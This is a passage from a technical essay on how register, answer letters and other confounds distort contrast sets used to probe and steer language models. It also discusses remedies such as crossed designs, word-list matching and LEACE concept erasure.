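Averaging the vectors from all six letter assignments produced balanced vectors that reduced the position effect relative to the meaning effect. With the original vectors, the position effect exceeded the meaning effect by 0.58 on average, and with the balanced ones it was 0.96 smaller. The balanced vectors had a weaker effect than the original ones when the answers kept their original letters, but a stronger effect when the model had to write out the label.

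The published CAA vectors for hallucination and refusal didn't depend on the answer letters, since they had 94% to 110% of their original effect after A and B were swapped. But their multiple-choice results did not reliably predict how CAA vectors affected free text. In two Llama 2 models, the refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice answers towards refusal but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy only in free text.

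A vector can also pick up answer labels from the choice of examples. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a reasoning task in which success on one type of item almost always meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment". Subtracting the failures from the successes then gives a vector for the label, regardless of how the model reasoned. One such vector lowered accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%.

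### Elaborate and terse writing

A vector that increases the intended behaviour usually changes others too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, initiative and refusal, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They built each vector by comparing prompts that express a behaviour with prompts that suppress it, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that changed the target behaviour as intended.

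Each vector steered the model at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four replies per prompt and strength. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers then computed

side effect of i on j = (usable range of strengths for i) × (average slope of j's score)

For example, if the score for explanation depth rises by 0.1 per unit of strength and the usable range is 5 units, the side effect is 0.5 points.

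Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the table of side effects. It ran from concise replies at one end to initiative, deep explanations and step-by-step help at the other. Many vectors with different names therefore made the model's writing more elaborate or more terse.

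This may be partly a register effect, because the situation influences how much a writer explains. A tutor spells out steps that a colleague would leave out of a short message. But the pattern doesn't match any of Biber's dimensions. His features are rates, so a reply can double in length without changing its register scores. It can also gain three useful steps while its grammar stays the same.

Length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects, so register and content could both have contributed. Ong and colleagues didn't count grammatical features, so their data can't separate the two. Scoring the steered replies on Biber's dimensions and comparing replies of equal length would show how much of the pattern is register.

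The judge could also have produced some of it by giving detailed replies higher scores on many behaviours. Ong and colleagues argue against this because the main pattern in unsteered replies explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variance. However, unsteered replies probably vary less in detail than steered ones, and each entry in the table of side effects averages many replies, which reduces noise. Blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

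The contrast sets are another possible cause. Prompts that encourage thoroughness or initiative probably elicit more explanation than prompts that suppress these traits, which would put the same elaborate style into many vectors. Rebuilding the vectors from examples matched for detail would test this. Matching wouldn't remove every side effect, since about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed the main pattern.

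A low cosine between two vectors doesn't rule out side effects. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine is the same whichever vector is used for steering, so it can't predict these opposite effects. The best of five similarity measures explained only 23% of the variation in side effects.

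### Matching word lists

AutoLexSteer tries to prevent unwanted differences by replacing sentences and answers with short word lists. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", Wang and colleagues asked a model to guess a word from clues:

- Positive: money, finance, teller, account
- Negative: money, finance, bonds, reserve

The shared clues keep both lists on the same subject, and the other clues point to different words. GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, with an instruction to make the two lists "similar in style, length, and difficulty". Four filters then reduced them to about 130:

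- A program removed lists that gave the answer away or differed in length by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o checked the clues and whether the lists were balanced.
- A probe had to separate the lists using the model's activations, with an AUROC of at least 0.70.
- The last step removed near-duplicates.

Word lists remove much of the grammatical difference in register, because they have no contractions, passives or relative clauses. The words themselves can still differ in formality. In the lists for "guilt" and "shame", for example, "culpable" is more formal than "blush". Wang and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to judge whether style was balanced and didn't measure register.

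The vectors steered fairly precisely, scoring 1.28 on sentences that suited the target word and only 0.18 on unrelated ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to behaviours and compared it with CAA on Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, a high score is good on relevant prompts but bad on harmless or unrelated ones, where it means that the model refuses or disagrees when it shouldn't.

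| Vector | Refusal: relevant prompts | Refusal: other prompts | Honesty: relevant prompts | Honesty: other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| CAA | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Word lists | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The word lists did better on every measure, but we can't attribute this to the matching alone, because the word-list method also avoids answer letters, uses different training material and averages three vectors for each behaviour. Wang and colleagues didn't compare matched and unmatched word lists, which would be a fair test of matching.

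The closest evidence comes from removing one filter at a time. With all the filters, the score for target words was 1.28. It fell to 1.18 without the first filter, which checks length among other things, to 1.11 without GPT-4o's check, and to 0.84 without the probe. The probe therefore mattered most, and it selects for separation rather than balance. It could work against matching, because a leftover difference in style also makes two lists easier to separate.

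### The best detector is not the best steering vector

Researchers often steer with a probe's direction to check that the probe has found the right concept. If the behaviour changes as expected, they take this as support for the probe. The check assumes that the same direction should do both jobs well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this assumption with a series of directions that runs from a probe to the difference of means d:

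w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

Here Σ is again the covariance within the two halves, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is 0, w is the corrected direction Σ⁻¹d described earlier. As λ grows, w turns toward d.

A small example shows why the two jobs can favour different directions. Suppose doubt raises an activation's first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Within each half, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8.

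| λ | Direction | AUROC as a detector | Cosine with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| no limit | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The best detector subtracts most of the second coordinate, because this cancels variation unrelated to doubt. Steering along the same direction would lower the second coordinate, even though doubt doesn't affect it.

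Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering would make any direction look more effective, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally. For both concepts in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to d than the best detector was.

For truthfulness, the best detectors changed the models' preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as d did. For sentiment, the best detectors steered about as well as d, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used matched texts for detection and steering, but the gap between the best detector and the best steering direction remained. The researchers computed the directions from the formula, so the exact figures may not apply to probes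 trained in other ways.

A probe can therefore be a good detector even if steering with its direction has little effect. Steering with d instead doesn't solve the problem, because it tests a different vector. Across the six combinations, d had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89 as a detector, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best directions.

The difference of means, d, can also be more affected by a confound than the corrected direction, as it was in the doubt example when one text in ten broke the pattern. Steering with d might then change the text a lot, but mostly by making it more formal. Successful steering is good evidence for a probe only if the researcher steers with the probe's own direction and the intended behaviour changes by more than a shift in register, length or choice of answer letter would explain.

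## How to build and check a contrast set

Suppose a company wants to know when its chatbot gives medical advice, and a researcher looks for a direction that would show this. Clinical guidelines are full of medical advice and casual chats contain little of it, so the researcher takes the positives from guidelines and the negatives from chats. Here is an invented example of each:

- Guideline: "Adults with a sprained ankle should apply ice for up to 20 minutes at a time."
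- Chat: "lol we got soaked at the match but it was so worth it"

A probe would separate these two sets almost perfectly, and the score would say very little about medical advice.

### Defining the concept

The researcher first needs to define the concept and specify what can vary without changing it. For example, a text might count as medical advice if it recommends an action to someone for the sake of their health, whatever its tone, length, layout, speaker or the illness it discusses. This definition excludes "Ice reduces swelling", which is medical but doesn't recommend an action, and "Turn the water off before you change the washer", which is advice about plumbing.

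This definition already shows a problem with the chats. They differ from the guidelines both in topic and in whether they advise anyone, so the direction could follow either. Let m be the shift in activations for a medical topic and a the shift for advice, and assume that the two simply add up. If a share s of the negatives are medical texts without advice and the rest are advice about other things, the difference of means is

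d = (m + a) − [s·m + (1 − s)·a] = (1 − s)·m + s·a

When the positives are medical advice, d is a direction for advice of any kind if the negatives are all medical texts that give no advice, and a direction for medicine if they are all plumbing tips. If the topic shifts activations three times as far as the advice does, topic and advice contribute equally to d when 75% of the negatives are medical texts and the rest are plumbing tips.

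### Listing confounds and filling the cells

Field, tenor and mode, which describe the situation behind a register, can serve as a checklist.

| Variable | Guidelines | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| Field | diagnosis and treatment | sport, films, weekend plans |
| Tenor | experts addressing clinicians | friends talking as equals |
| Mode | edited, with numbered recommendations | typed quickly in short turns |

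The list should also include differences that come from how the texts were collected, such as length, final punctuation and whether a person or a model wrote them.

The next step is to collect texts in which content and register vary independently. The first four rows below cover each combination of medical advice or none with formal or casual language. The last two add non-medical advice.

| Text | Medical topic | Advice | Formal |
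|---|---|---|---|
| "Adults with a sprained ankle should apply ice for up to 20 minutes at a time." | yes | yes | yes |
| "put some ice on that ankle, 20 mins max" | yes | yes | no |
| "Ankle sprains are among the most common sports injuries." | yes | no | yes |
| "my ankle's the size of a grapefruit lol" | yes | no | no |
| "Householders should close the stopcock before replacing a washer." | no | yes | yes |
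| "turn the water off before you touch that tap" | no | yes | no |

Each column also shows which texts would score high if the direction tracked only that property. Transcripts of a nurses' helpline could supply casual advice, and a hospital's annual report could supply formal medical text without advice. The positives and negatives should contain the same share of formal texts. A register audit can then show whether the casual advice is as casual as the casual complaints.

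### Running the checks

A surface baseline, in this case a classifier that counts words, comes first because it doesn't need the model. It would probably score near 1 on the original guidelines and chats. It should do worse on the crossed texts but won't fall to 0.5, because words such as "should" and "try" are a normal part of giving advice. Training both the baseline and the probe on formal texts and testing them on casual ones is more informative. If the probe does much better, it has picked up something the word counts missed, but that could still be a confound.

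The researcher can then vary the framing, for example by placing the same advice in a leaflet, a letter, a forum reply and a phone call, and extract a direction from each. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes a similar design, with separate vectors from open-ended English prompts, open-ended French prompts and multiple-choice questions. If the directions agree, none of these framings is responsible for the result, although something the framings share might be. If the directions disagree, as Noël's did, the contrast set needs more than one framing.

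The most direct test of the register explanation uses only texts on which concept and register disagree, here casual medical advice and formal text without medical advice, and these should come from new sources. An AUROC well below 0.5 would show that register outweighs advice in the direction. An AUROC near 1 would show that advice outweighs register, but not that register has no influence. For example, if advice adds 1 point to a text's score and formality adds 0.5, casual advice scores 1 and formal non-advice scores 0.5, so the AUROC is 1 even though formality affects the score. To detect this effect, the researcher also has to compare formal and casual texts with the same label.

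In the last check, the researcher edits individual texts. A formal version of "put some ice on that ankle" should get nearly the same score as the original. Changing "should apply ice" to "often apply ice" turns the guideline into a statement of fact, so its score should drop. If both results hold across many texts, differences between sources can't explain them, because the researcher is comparing each text with a version of itself. The direction might still respond to the word "should", which the researcher can test by inserting it into texts without advice, as Ma and colleagues did with their tokens.

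### What rewriting adds

Language models usually do the rewriting, and they tend to change more than the researcher asks. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models from three providers rewrote personal narratives. The rewrites had fewer function words and first-person pronouns, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in recollections that were already formal, so the models seem to move different texts toward a common register. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced what they added more than what they removed. In *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026), paraphrases meant to protect privacy shifted similarly on Biber's dimensions, becoming more informational and losing markers of interaction and emotion.

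The instruction can also combine several changes. To reverse the structure of a text, Tran and colleagues told a model to make long, digressive texts concise and allowed it to change sentence length and paragraph breaks. This may be one reason their "structure" rewrites changed so many other aspects of style.

*RATE* (2024) proposes a remedy, developed for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. It compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite and leaves out the original. In the medical example, a model would turn the advice about ice into a statement of fact and then back into advice. Both texts would then have the model's style, so most of the style's effect would cancel in the comparison. This works only if the second rewrite adds little to the effect of the first. The method may also leave too little casual language in the casual cells, because rewriting removes some of it.

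### Negative examples in AxBench

Researchers building a large benchmark can't give each concept this much attention. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) built contrast sets for 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini chose a genre (text, code or maths), then answered 72 instructions from that genre and worked the concept into every answer.

The negatives are ordinary answers with no added concept. To save money, all concepts share them, and their instructions are 70% text, 15% code and 15% maths. By this description, genre is only partly matched, and 30% of the negatives for "gives medical advice" would be code or maths. The match may be closer than this, because the data set has 216 shared negatives, three times as many as a concept needs, so each of the three genres may have its own set of 72. Even then, the "text" genre would include everything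 from guidelines to chat.

The two halves also come from different models. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives, and the Gemma model under study wrote the negatives. A classifier that only counted words reached an average AUROC of 0.914, close to the 0.942 reached by the difference of means. Wu and colleagues say this baseline exploits statistical biases in machine-written data.

The test data include harder negatives, in which a word related to the concept has another meaning. An invented example for medical advice is "The film has just the right dose of humour." GPT-4o-mini wrote these negatives as well, so a direction that only separated the two authors' text would fail on them. But the training data contain no such examples, and a sentence that uses "dose" in another sense doesn't test whether the direction separates medical advice from medical facts.

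### Minimal pairs, crossed designs and adjustment

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ only in the target concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 100 subjects for a template, which gave pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Length, grammar and topic can't explain the resulting direction, but it may represent little more than the words "happy" and "sad". Similarly, pairs that differ only in "should" may give a direction for the word itself.

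Minimal pairs can still be unbalanced as a group. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) warns that an age direction built mostly from old men also contains gender, and recommends balanced pairs. Related concepts can be hard to separate even when the pairs are well matched. In one of the models that Scherbakov and colleagues studied, the warmth-versus-coldness direction had a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the empathy-versus-indifference direction. The two differed by more than extraction noise, but a detector for one would usually respond to the other too. The directions for medical advice and caring about someone might be similarly close.

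A crossed design balances averages and doesn't require matching sentences, so the texts can be more natural. Its main difficulty is filling the rare cells. Statistical adjustment works with unbalanced data instead. The researcher computes the difference between positives and negatives separately for formal and casual texts, then averages the two results. In the toy model this removes the register gap completely, but the rare cells make the estimate noisier. With 1,000 texts per half and a 90/10 split, the sampling variance is proportional to

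¼ × 2 × (1/900 + 1/100) = 0.0056

compared with 0.0020 for a 50/50 split. The unbalanced set therefore needs about 2.8 times as many texts for the same precision. If all the advice is formal and everything else is casual, no adjustment is possible.

### Erasing register from the activations

Another remedy leaves the texts alone and removes the confound from the activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It whitens the data, projects out the direction that separates the averages, and then reverses the whitening. For two classes, this amounts to

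r(x) = x − s(x)·g, with s(x) = gᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g)

Here g is the average activation on formal text minus the average activation on casual text, μ is the average of all the activations, and Σ is their covariance.

Suppose the first coordinate represents medical advice and the second formality. As in the doubt example, the gap between texts with and without the concept is 1 on the first coordinate and 3 on the second, and the random scatter has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a crossed set, the formal texts average (0.5, 3) and the casual ones (0.5, 0), so g is (0, 3) and erasure changes only the second coordinate. If 90% of the texts with advice and 10% of the others are formal, the formal texts average (0.9, 3) and the casual ones (0.1, 0). Then g is (0.8, 3), so the formality direction also has a component along the advice coordinate. For a formal text with advice, s is about 0.51,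 and erasure subtracts (0.40, 1.52).

| Text | Before | After erasure, crossed set | After erasure, 90/10 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal advice | (1, 3) | (1, 1.5) | (0.60, 1.48) |
| Casual advice | (1, 0) | (1, 1.5) | (1.36, 1.33) |
| Formal, no advice | (0, 3) | (0, 1.5) | (−0.36, 1.67) |
| Casual, no advice | (0, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (0.40, 1.52) |

In this example, erasure works as the researcher wants with the crossed set. With the 90/10 set, it corrects the direction but makes advice harder to detect. The cosine between the difference of means and advice rises from 0.38 to 0.98. However, formal advice and casual non-advice, which make up 90% of the texts, end up close together. A detector that reads only the advice coordinate has an AUROC of 0.92 before erasure, but afterwards any linear detector gets at most 0.67 on texts with the same mix. Register also remains, since casual advice now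 scores 0.76 higher than formal advice on the first coordinate.

### What removal costs in practice

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two problems in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one, close to the 90/10 split above.

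After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while that of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. The tubes were still detectable among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. A proof by He and colleagues shows that when the task and the confound are associated, no linear erasure can equalise the averages both overall and within each task label without also destroying the linear signal for the task.

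They therefore erased the tube direction within each diagnosis. In the medical-advice example, this means comparing formal with casual texts twice, once among texts with advice and once among texts without it. Both comparisons give the correct direction, (0, 3). The linear probe for collapsed lungs then reached 0.865, and tubes were about as detectable as after ordinary LEACE. But this version needs enough examples of all four combinations of tube and diagnosis, and they had only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung to fit it.

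The loss is smaller when the association is weak. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes in photographs, most of them weakly associated, the main part of the loss averaged between 0.011 and 0.014. After linear erasure, linear classifiers could barely detect the erased attribute in new images (0.538 to 0.554), but small neural networks could still detect it (0.863 to 0.903).

In language models too, removing one concept can weaken a related one. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to remove gender stereotypes about occupations while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.02. LEACE lowered this multiplier to 7.68. Their method, which preserves the covariance between activations and the task label, lowered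 it only to 13.43. In Llama 2 7B, however, their method raised the multiplier from 15.71 to 24.27, so it can distort what it is meant to preserve. They also prove that their method makes no difference to a linear probe retrained without a penalty on large weights, and report that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

Erasure works best when the confound has little to do with the content. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) removed information about language from vectors representing Swiss court summaries, many of which described the same case in two languages. In the best case, the matching summary ranked first in 83% of searches, up from 18%. Erasers fitted to remove the source of a text in two other collections did not reduce performance on outside benchmarks. But the method needs a label for every text, and removing the source didn't help when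 there were dozens of sources with only a few articles each.

A researcher who uses erasure should also check for side effects. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the erasure method LEACE with random erasures of the same size in the language model BERT. It reports 11 checks of whether erasure affected only the intended concept, and three of them failed.

For a new contrast set, balancing the texts seems better than erasure. Erasure within labels needs examples in all four cells, and a researcher who has them can usually balance them without altering any activations. Erasure is more useful when the researcher can't add texts and has too few to discard any.

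### When register belongs to the concept

The main objection to this procedure is that register may be part of what the researcher wants to find. "The tenant shall vacate the premises" and "you've gotta move out" can express the same obligation, but only the first is legal language. If a researcher matched legal and ordinary texts on passives, long nouns and "shall", the remaining differences might be in topics such as rent and courts. Politeness is even harder to separate from wording. "Would you mind closing the door?" is polite largely because of how it is phrased. Matching texts on such wording could make the model appear to have no direction for politeness.

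Fan and colleagues found erasure less useful when a court summary's relevance depended on how it combined facts, judgments and framing.

Matching can also produce strange texts. Clinical guidelines are rarely written in chat slang, and few people write "a chef is sad". The AxBench prompt allowed answers to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Since the ordinary negatives had no such insertions, incoherence could become a confound. A direction found from strange texts may also work poorly on the natural text that a monitor has to process.

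Keeping the correlation can also help in practice. If medical advice is nearly always formal where a detector will be used, formality is useful evidence for as long as that remains true. Formality probably wouldn't help the company in the example, because a chatbot may explain a tax form in much the same register as a treatment.

The best reply is to limit the claim according to what the contrast holds fixed. The original set supports only the claim that a direction separates clinical guidelines from chats. The crossed set supports a claim about medical advice in two registers. For legal language, a researcher could compare leases with conversations about renting and claim to have found how legal wording differs from everyday wording on that subject. All three claims can be correct, but the legal one needs the difference in register that the crossed medical set removes.

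Human readers can help decide whether register belongs to a concept. The researcher could show them the rewritten texts and ask whether each one still gives medical advice, or is still polite. If most say yes, register can vary without changing the concept. If they disagree, the researcher can report both the total difference, cu + (p − q)rv, and the difference within each register, cu, to show how much register contributes.

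A narrower claim is also less useful. The company wanted to detect medical advice in any conversation, and a direction tested on only two registers of written English may not do that. To claim more, the researcher would have to test it on other kinds of text, such as transcripts of speech or text in other languages.
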